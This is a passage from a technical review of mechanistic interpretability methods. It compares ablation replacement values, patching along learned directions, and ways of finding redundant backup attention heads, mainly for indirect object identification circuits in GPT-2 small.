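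Self-repair biases the results in the opposite direction under every method. Changing the replacement value can't by itself reveal a backup that does little until the Name Movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues zeroed each head alone, their score for ranking the documented backups above other heads was 0.603, compared with 0.5 for chance. They raised it to 0.941 without changing the replacement value, by comparing each head's effect before and after removing the Name Movers.

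The biases can also partly cancel. For example, zeroing a head may remove a useful constant, while the final normalization reduces the measured damage. The total effect can therefore look plausible even when the replacement value has biased it.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least harm. For a component A, let M(x) be the intact model's output on prompt x, and M(x, A = a) its output when A is fixed at the value a. The optimal constant is

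a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(x, A = a), M(x) ) ]

E is the average over prompts from the task, and L is the loss, for which they use KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The importance of A is the average loss that remains at a*. They describe it as a measure of how well the model could have done on this task without the component.

The best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant must be at least as good as either. Resampling draws a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over the constants it might draw, and the best constant can't do worse than that average. Any extra damage from another of these methods must come from spoofing, because the best constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements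 do.

There is no formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, so in practice they find a good constant, which may not be the best one. They compared six replacements on the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The "matched prompt" method takes the component's output from the same sentence with different names, as in noising:

| Replacement | Average damage (KL) | Median share of damage that remains with the optimal constant | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
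|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the spoofing interpretation is right, most of the damage measured under zero, mean and resample ablation came from the replacement values. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from ablation with the matched prompt. This difference may reflect the loss of constant contributions as well as disruption, since zero ablation is the only one of the six methods that always removes those contributions.

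The matched prompt shares its template, place and object with the original, so a component's output on it is less likely to conflict with the rest of the network. That output also preserves some information about the original prompt, which can make the component look less important than it is. Substituting it typically does about as much damage as substituting the optimal constant, but the average damage is more than eight times as high. The two methods must therefore disagree strongly about a few components whose replacement does a lot of damage with a matched prompt.

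Li and Janson treat the high correlation with matched prompts as support for their method, because they consider matched prompts the best of the earlier options. This correlation is a limited test, because both methods assign an importance of exactly zero to any component that writes the same value on every prompt, even if the behaviour depends on that value.

Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of backup heads either. If another head can do the same job, the minimum damage will be low, however much the ablated head contributed. The constant that minimises the damage could even be the one that activates the backups most strongly. Optimal ablation should therefore understate the contribution of redundant heads at least as much as the other methods that remove all information about the prompt.

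The best constant for head A may also change once head B is removed. Fitting new constants for each set of heads minimizes the damage from removing that set, but the joint test then uses different constants from the single tests, so some of the measured interaction between A and B could come from that change. Keeping the constants from the single tests avoids this, though they may no longer be optimal. Because the best constants depend on what else is removed, Li and Janson couldn't use optimal ablation inside search methods that test thousands of candidate circuits one after another.

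### Smaller circuits and sharper locations

The choice of replacement also affects how much of a model's behaviour a small circuit seems to explain. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections and ablated everything else. Using optimal constants brought the circuit's predictions closer to the full model's, and the remaining loss was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

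The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as further evidence for their method, reasoning that researchers who studied the model so carefully had probably found the important parts. But fitted constants can also supply a useful fixed signal that the circuit lacks, in which case the circuit would get credit for something it doesn't do.

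In a separate experiment, the choice of replacement affected where a fact seemed to be located. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and disrupted the tokens that name the subject, either by adding random noise, which is the usual method, or by substituting a fitted constant. They then restored the outputs of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability each group of layers recovered.

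With noise, the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2% at the last token, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7%. Much of the faint effect across the middle layers therefore depended on the noise. Nobody knows the true location, so the sharper result from the constant isn't necessarily more accurate.

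### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues judge a replacement by where it lands on their dose scale, on which +1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 makes it neutral and −1 reverses it. If a component has the value a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, a replacement v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

Standard ablations fix v and leave the dose to the data, so it differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

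If a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, Δ is −4, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which is a much stronger signal for "false" than the neuron's normal value on a false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +4 and the dose is +2, which strengthens the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore makes both statements look false instead of removing the neuron's signal.

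The two doses sum to zero, so the average over both statements would look neutral if later layers responded linearly. In the experiments, the response levelled off beyond −1, so large doses in opposite directions may not cancel.

Mean ablation comes closer to neutral. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4.5, the dose is +0.25 on the true statement and −0.25 on the false one. For another pair of statements, with neuron values of 4.1 and 3.9, the midpoint is still 4, but the same replacement gives the first statement a dose of 2 × (−0.5) / (−0.2) = +5 because the two values are closer together.

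Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation in their models. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the doses for two Name Movers:

| Head | Median dose | Prompt pairs with a dose beyond ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.00 | 8% |
| 9.6 | +0.03 | 40% |

Mean ablation is therefore neutral for the median pair, but not on many individual prompts. For head 9.6, it is not neutral on two in five pairs.

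Ahmad and colleagues call the range from −1 to +1 the region of naturally occurring values. This range is specific to each pair of prompts, so a dose outside it isn't necessarily abnormal for the head. In the example, a dose of +5 only moves the neuron from 4.1 to 4.5, which is well within its usual range on other statements. A dose can be large simply because the two prompts in a pair have similar outputs, since it is calculated by dividing by the difference between them. The 40% for head 9.6 would be more worrying if the replacement were also far from the head's original outputs in absolute terms, which the dose alone doesn't show.

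Resampling gives the most variable doses when the other prompts come from the same task. If half of them have the same answer as the original, about half the replacements are near +1 and remove almost nothing, while the rest are near −1 and reverse the signal. When the replacements come from ordinary text instead, the average dose depends on what the component usually outputs on that text. If that output is close to zero, resampling resembles zero ablation with added noise.

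These differences affect estimates of self-repair as well as damage. A neutral replacement moves the signal from +1 to 0, while a full reversal moves it to −1, so a later head that responds in proportion will compensate twice as much for the reversal. Based on its measured slope, Negative Name Mover 10.7 would raise the margin by about 0.9 after a neutral replacement and 1.8 after a full reversal. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of repair from the same head even if it worked identically in both.

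### How faithfulness scores change

Faithfulness tests often ablate more than a hundred heads at once, so they are especially sensitive to the choice of replacement. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2024 by repeating the original IOI test with small changes. In the original test, Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% by replacing whole heads with means and keeping each circuit head active only at the token positions where it was supposed to work.

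Replacing the means with outputs from single prompts lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every position, including the positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating individual connections at specific positions best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median score well over 100%.

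Seemingly minor details of the method also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, and it was higher for sentences with the names in one order than in the other. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for individual prompts than when they divided one average margin by the other. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

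They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

Later work has confirmed the sensitivity. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same IOI circuits under three replacements. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average margin as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with everything ablated. The first circuit is the one found by hand, and the other three come from automatic searches:

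| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from the full model under mean ablation and the closest under resampling. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their resampling scores. The manual circuit had no such advantage, and its score still dropped by about a third when they switched from mean ablation to resampling.

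Using means instead of resampling doesn't always raise a circuit's score. On a second task, in which a small model fills in argument names in Python function documentation, the manual circuit again scored higher with means than with resampling (1.017 against 0.765), but two of the three automatically found circuits scored lower.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a circuit under optimal ablation makes the same mistakes as the model, which Li and Janson had not checked. With optimal constants, the manual IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on nearly every prompt the model got right, but on only 10.0% of those it got wrong. Agreement on those errors was 15.2% with means and 40.6% with resampling. Resampling isn't clearly better, because it also lowered agreement on the correct answers to 91.2%, and a circuit that errs more often will match more of the model's errors.

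GPT-2 small makes a mistake on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts. Constants that minimize the average loss will mostly suit the prompts the model gets right, which may be why a circuit tested with them reproduces so few of the model's errors. A low loss under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that a circuit can do the task, but much weaker evidence that it works the way the full model does.

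Some findings hold when the replacement value changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Zeroing one task's circuit hurt a second task about as much as zeroing the second task's own circuit did. The conclusion held when they used means instead of zeros. Their test compares two ablations of the same kind, so a bias that affects both equally would largely cancel out.

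*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that is given sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to continue the pattern. Ablating a small group of heads reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary-addition answers to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an output matched to each prompt. This is strong evidence that the group matters for the off-by-one pattern. But the three methods might still have produced different margins between the two answers, which scores of exactly 0% and 100% would not show.

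## What goes wrong when a whole head or layer is removed?

A head can write several signals at once, at several positions and for several later components. Ablating the whole head removes all of these signals, so the measured damage is their combined effect, even if the replacement value is perfect.

### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a head writes along two directions during the IOI task. One raises the margin by 2.0 and the other lowers it by 1.8. If nothing else in the model responds, removing each part has these effects:

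| Removed | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| The whole head | −0.2 |
| Only the helpful direction | −2.0 |
| Only the harmful direction | +1.8 |

If a head has effects that cancel out, a researcher who ablates the whole head would conclude that it hardly matters. Backup heads 10.2 and 11.9 in GPT-2 small may be real examples, since they copy both names and so barely change the difference between the names' logits.

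In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions inside heads and MLP layers. They used singular value decomposition to split each component's weight matrices into perpendicular directions, then learned a number between 0 and 1 for each direction. The lower the number, the more the direction's input came from a corrupted prompt. They trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. A small share of the directions was enough for IOI, and the Name Movers seemed to carry several overlapping functions on different directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) also found that a few directions account for the attention of most GPT-2 heads on IOI prompts.

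These results don't prove that each direction has its own function, because the decomposition gives perpendicular directions for any matrix. The evidence would be stronger if two directions responded to different inputs, or if different later components read them.

### Several jobs in one head

Whole-head ablation can also overstate a head's role in a particular step. Suppose a head copies the right name at the end of the sentence, which adds 1 to the margin. At an earlier position, the same head writes a signal that later heads use, and losing that signal lowers the margin by 2. Ablating the head at every position then lowers the margin by 3, three times what the copying contributes.

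Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much position matters in one example. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B pairs of movie reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching the residual stream at either word alone moved the answer about half as far as patching every position. Patching the whole layer doesn't show that the evidence came from two places.

Several later components can also use the same head's output. A later head can use it to form queries or keys, which determine where that head attends, or values, which determine what it copies. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) used this distinction to ablate single pathways between heads in a two-layer model. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers also respond to the Name Movers' output, so ablating a Name Mover measures only the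 net effect of losing its output and changing their response.

Li and Subramani compared the circuits for different tasks and found that the shared components were mostly MLP layers, while heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task. Removing an MLP layer is therefore more likely than removing a head to damage several tasks at once. But an MLP layer is a much larger unit than a head, and two tasks can use the same layer without using the same neurons.

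### Removing a whole layer

Ablating a layer removes all its heads at once. If some of those heads are interchangeable, the layer can look essential even if the model needs only one of them. Michel and colleagues' translation model is a likely example, since most of its layers worked about as well with a single head. Later layers can still compensate for the loss of a whole layer, as in the Hydra effect.

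Heads in the same layer can also cancel each other. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains Name Mover 10.0, Negative Name Mover 10.7 and four documented backups, so ablating the layer measures only their combined effect.

### Computations spread over several heads

Sometimes no single head is the right unit of analysis. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studied this with transformers trained on sequences whose correct computation is known. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the model must update its estimate of each factor separately. In a closely related task, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that models store each factor in its own subspace of about two dimensions, at right angles to the others.

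Separate storage doesn't require separate heads. The task fixes only the total that all the heads write into each factor's subspace, not how they divide the work. Suppose two factors each need an update of 1, and two heads supply it:

| Arrangement | Head A writes (factor 1, factor 2) | Head B writes (factor 1, factor 2) | Left after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
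| Shared equally | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Partly cancelling | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |

The intact model computes the same thing in every row, but ablating head A gives three different results. In the last row, the ablation reverses the update for factor 1 and doubles the update for factor 2.

In the trained models, some heads specialized in one factor, some worked together on one factor, and some contributed to several. The mix depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the statistics of the sequences. The study introduces "effective subspace attention" to measure the heads' combined computation. This measure combines where the heads attend with what they write into one factor's subspace, and it can recover a precise computation even when the individual attention patterns look meaningless.

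It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows the correct computation in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a language model's attention weights into subcomponents and found that most of the query and key subcomponents had nonzero weights in every head. The paper describes this as only weak evidence that the computations span several heads.

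### What finer interventions isolate

Researchers can replace something smaller than a head or layer:

| Unit replaced | What the test isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One position | The component's work at that token | The same information at other tokens |
| One path | What one component sends directly to another | Effects through other routes |
| One direction | One signal within an output | Signals that need several directions |
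| One neuron | One unit of an MLP layer | Functions spread over many neurons |

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to measure direct effects on the logits, can also test the path from head A to a later head B. The researcher gives B the input

x_B′ = x_B − o_A + o_A′

where x_B is B's normal input, o_A is A's normal output and o_A′ is its replacement. All other components still receive o_A. The result shows whether B uses A's output, without including A's effect on the rest of the model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 paths if the query, key and value count separately.

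Ahmad and colleagues worked at an even finer scale in their dose experiments, using single neurons and single directions. Smaller units mix fewer functions but are more likely to have substitutes.

### How a patch can create a false location

Patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a small network that copies its input x. Its hidden layer and output are

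h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The value h₁ changes with the input but can't affect the output, so it is called causally disconnected. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in a signal from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The original hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1.
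2. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂. The patch splits this difference between the two, adding 2 to each.
3. The new hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is what an input of 5 would produce, although h₃ did not change. If the researcher replaces all of h₁ and h₂ instead, the hidden state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Replacing the value along this one direction therefore changes the output, even though replacing the larger subspace that contains it does not.

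Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Movers which of the first two names is the repeated one. MLP layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and had not seemed to matter. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They searched both this layer's neurons and the residual stream just after it, then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders:

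| Patched at the last token | Share of margin lost | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the Name Movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

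Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the original answer, so patching the learned direction had an effect that patching the full layer did not. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. These weights turn 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction doesn't show that the layer learned anything about name order.

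The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the part that the Name Movers can't read. The paper recommends searching in the residual stream because every earlier component's output at that position passes through it.

They acknowledge that the MLP result could also arise if the layer contained two genuine signals that cancel, like the two directions in the imaginary head above. They consider this less likely because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and they doubt that so many strong signals would cancel almost exactly.

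### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, a method some of them developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that patching can have these effects but reject the word "illusion". They think a well-supported case would reveal latent causal structure in the model.

Wu and colleagues show that the genuine direction in the small network, h₃, can also fail the test. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves a shorter vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has only 20% of the original effect. They expect rescaling this vector to length 1, as is normal for a patch along a direction, to reduce the effect further, but by the arithmetic it restores the full effect. The illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling, so the test can't identify the genuine direction in this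 network either way. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP layer, where the part that affects the output can point in many directions instead of just one.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the margin without changing the answer. This objection is weaker for IOI, where the average margin is about 3.5 logits and a 46.7% loss is roughly 1.6 logits. As Makelov and colleagues argue, several components can carry a signal together even if none can change the answer alone.

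The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may insert the other prompt's answer and fail on any other fact. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Both groups found a direction for name order in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues then searched the individual heads in that layer and found no direction that changed any answers. A direction in heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed less than 20% of answers, compared with about 48% for the output of all the layer's heads. This suggests that the signal is spread over several heads, although a single head could supply much of the margin without changing an answer.

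The remaining dispute is partly about what it means to locate a behaviour. Localization claims are usually about how the unpatched model works, and patching a learned direction can make the model do things it may not otherwise do. Patching the whole MLP layer has almost no effect, which is a good reason to doubt that the unpatched model uses the learned direction, although signals within the layer could still be cancelling each other.

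### Why a larger effect is not better evidence

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a part can have more effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and w the gradient of the margin, which gives its sensitivity to each direction. If the margin responds linearly, the effect of patching the whole state and the largest effect of any single direction are

whole = w·Δ

largest = ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

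If w and Δ are at right angles, patching the whole state has no effect. Patching only along the direction halfway between them still has an effect of ½‖w‖‖Δ‖, and patching the rest of the state has an equal and opposite effect. Almost any component therefore contains parts that cancel, whether or not those parts correspond to separate functions.

Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find these directions. On the movie reviews, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as patching that whole state. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, the DAS direction moved the answer more than eight times as far, mainly by changing where later heads attended. Training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state removed most of this excess across the experiments.

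Having a larger effect than the whole state doesn't prove that a direction is false, either. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that share little information with one another, instead of selecting for large effects, and then patches them in the residual stream.

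### How common are hidden pathways?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention put models into states that don't occur naturally, which can activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether DAS finds such pathways by planting some in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt until an intervention activated them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got more than half their margin from those pathways.

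Liu and Chen then tested unmodified models by restricting later neurons to their normal ranges and checking whether the patched answer survived. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test on subject–verb agreement, where they had barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

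The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are compatible with Makelov and colleagues' findings, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where the risk should be lower. Liu and Chen's test can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

### When whole-head ablation is enough

Removing a whole head is enough to test whether a model can do without it, as in pruning. It can also measure the head's role in a task if the head does only one job there, its signals don't cancel, and no other component compensates. A large effect justifies a closer look at particular positions and paths before a researcher assigns the head a function, because the damage may come from other work the head does. A small effect is harder to interpret, because either cancelling signals or redundancy can hide the head's work.

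Finer tests can help tell these cases apart, but a researcher who patches a learned direction should also patch the whole component at the same position. If only the direction has an effect, the researcher needs further evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

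## Which methods find components that redundancy hides?

Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour score one component at a time in the intact model, where a backup head can get the same score as a head unrelated to the task. To find backups, researchers usually have to remove other components first or start from a corrupted prompt.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant head can be indistinguishable, using their imaginary model in which a perfectly dormant backup b supplies the answer only when the primary heads fail. They add an irrelevant head n, whose output no later component reads, and give both heads an activation of 1:

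| | Backup b | Irrelevant head n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the answer in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it once the primary heads are gone | 1 | 0 |

A search that records only activations, gradients and the effects of single ablations in the intact model cannot distinguish b from n, however it combines these measurements.

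The proof covers only a perfectly dormant backup and scores that use information about one head at a time. The documented backups in GPT-2 small are partly active, and their outputs tend to be large on the same prompts as the Name Movers' outputs. Ranking heads by that correlation gives an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.93, which is the chance that a documented backup outranks another head. Guessing would give 0.5. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96, but this requires already knowing what a backup for this task does.

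### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, compares each head's effect before and after the primary heads fail:

1. Choose a primary set S, such as the three Name Movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining head u alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each head u as well and record the further change in the logits.
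5. Rank the heads by how much the size of their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

If z(M) is the vector of logits after ablating the set M, the score is

score(u) = E[z(S) − z(S and u)] − E[z(∅) − z(u)]

E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E[v] = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the output nor E. The method uses the whole output distribution, so it doesn't need a right or wrong answer.

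The underlying change in a head's effect is the sum of all the Möbius terms that link the head to S. Measuring it for the 141 heads other than the Name Movers takes 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the intact run. Measuring only the pairwise terms takes 567 runs and gives slightly worse results. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, the whole procedure took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

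Because E squares the changes, heads that already have large effects tend to get higher scores. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. A head whose effect on the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a score of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. A head whose effect rises from 2.0 to 2.1 gets 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10 and ranks higher, although it has barely changed. Dividing the two values instead of subtracting them would reverse the order, with ratios of 9 and 1.1.

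### How well it recovers the documented backups

Conditional co-ablation ranked the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablations in the intact model. It did slightly better with other replacement values, reaching 0.974 with mean values. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method could score well just by favouring late heads. When Gong and colleagues compared only heads in those layers, the AUC was still 0.909.

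The paper gives two different AUCs for GradDrop, a gradient method and conditional co-ablation's strongest competitor in the intact model. The AUC is 0.815 in the abstract and main table but 0.665 in the appendix. The appendix value looks more reliable because the appendix also lists results for each of the four prompt samples, all between 0.652 and 0.677. Conditional co-ablation scores clearly higher than either value.

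Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight documented backup heads rank in the top eight, and about six rank in the top 20. Ranking by the ratio instead of the difference puts almost six in the top eight, with an AUC of 0.984. Gong and colleagues keep the difference because it is exactly linked to the interaction terms and because the ratio becomes unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero.

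Some of the apparent mistakes may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' list leaves out. On the second list, which Gong and colleagues built without removing any heads, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

To check that the ranking depends on which heads they remove, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the Name Movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in the output, and depth. With each of these as the primary set, the average AUC on new prompts was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so removing three heads that do similar damage is not enough to reveal the backups. Using the S-Inhibition Heads, which belong to the same circuit as the Name Movers, as the primary set gave an AUC of 0.688.

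### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

After removing the Name Movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random sets. The selected heads' response to the removal therefore affects the answer. But the size of the drop does not reliably show whether a list of backups is correct. Freezing the eight heads whose outputs correlated most with the Name Movers' lowered the margin by 1.97, although only three of them were documented backups.

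Another test measures how incomplete a circuit is. Gong and colleagues keep only the circuit's heads active, replace the outputs of all the others with averages, and record how far the margin falls when they also remove the Name Movers. The incompleteness is the difference between this fall and the fall in the full model:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
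| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads whose effects grew most | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads whose effects were largest after the removal | 0.18 |

In the abstract, incompleteness falls from 0.75 to 0.21, but the detailed tables consistently show a fall from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the selected heads therefore about halves the gap, a real improvement over adding random ones. The circuit in the last row has the lowest score even though it includes only one documented backup head, so a circuit can evidently reproduce the size of the model's response without containing the right heads.

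Gong and colleagues therefore also compared two knockouts, one removing the Name Movers and the eight selected heads, the other removing the Name Movers and the eight documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones, so the selected heads were only somewhat closer to the backups in their effect on the margin. The output distributions matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47 for random heads.

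### Other mechanisms and models

Documented backups exist only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so elsewhere Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly. They removed a set of primary heads, fixed one other head's output at its value in the intact model, and counted the further loss in performance as the repair that head had supplied. They did this for the Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads, Induction Heads and Duplicate Token Heads, using three prompt forms for each.

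The rank correlation between this measure and the conditional co-ablation score was positive in 11 of the 12 tests, but it averaged only +0.123 (95% confidence interval +0.047 to +0.201). It was +0.204 for the Name Movers and +0.030 for the Duplicate Token Heads. The score contains some information about which heads repair the damage, but on this evidence it predicts the full ranking poorly.

Suppression release may be one reason. When Negative Name Mover 10.7 goes from strong suppression to weak support, it contributes a lot to the repair, but the size of its effect on the margin shrinks. A score based on growth in the size of a head's effect would tend to rank such a head low, while the freezing test would count its contribution to the repair.

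Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by the method being tested, and measured the damage to the model's copying of repeated sequences. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did on average 6.7 times as much damage as removing ten random heads, with each model family weighted equally. Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was 22.5, accounts for much of that average.

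Without Qwen, the average ratio falls to 3.55, and ranking heads by single ablation in the intact model does better, at 4.41. Both averages are calculated from the published results. A method can score well on this test by removing any heads that copying depends on, whether or not they are backups. The results therefore show that the selected heads matter for copying, but not that comparing the two states finds more backups than ordinary rankings do.

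### Testing groups of heads

A researcher with unlimited computing time could ablate every group of heads and would not need a primary set. To see what a backup does once all three Name Movers are gone, the researcher would have to test groups of four heads, and GPT-2 small has 17.2 million of these. At the speed Gong and colleagues report for their ablations, that would take about four days on one GPU. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, testing only the groups of three would take about a year.

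Exhaustive tests become practical once other evidence has narrowed the candidates. The three Name Movers and eight backups have only 2,048 combinations, which would take less than a minute to test at the same speed. Researchers first found the backups through targeted knockouts of this kind, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the approach doesn't scale and is no longer standard practice.

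### Combining noising and denoising

Denoising offers a cheaper way to find interchangeable parts, since restoring either one alone brings the answer back.

Chen and colleagues build this into existing searches for circuits, which mostly use noising alone. They adapt three methods:

- ACDC tests connections one after another and permanently removes any whose loss changes the output by less than a threshold. In the combined version, it adds the change under noising to the change under denoising and applies the threshold to the sum.
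- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. The combined version adds gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs.
- Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. Chen and colleagues train one set of weights under noising and another under denoising, then average them, because training on both goals together can make them interfere.

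Each adaptation roughly doubles the computation, regardless of the number of connections. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. Removing the combined circuit from GPT-2 small damaged performance more than removing the noising circuit, as expected if the combined circuit includes more of the substitutes. The improvement was largest for EAP, whose gradients in the clean run miss both members of an interchangeable pair, while the other two methods usually keep one.

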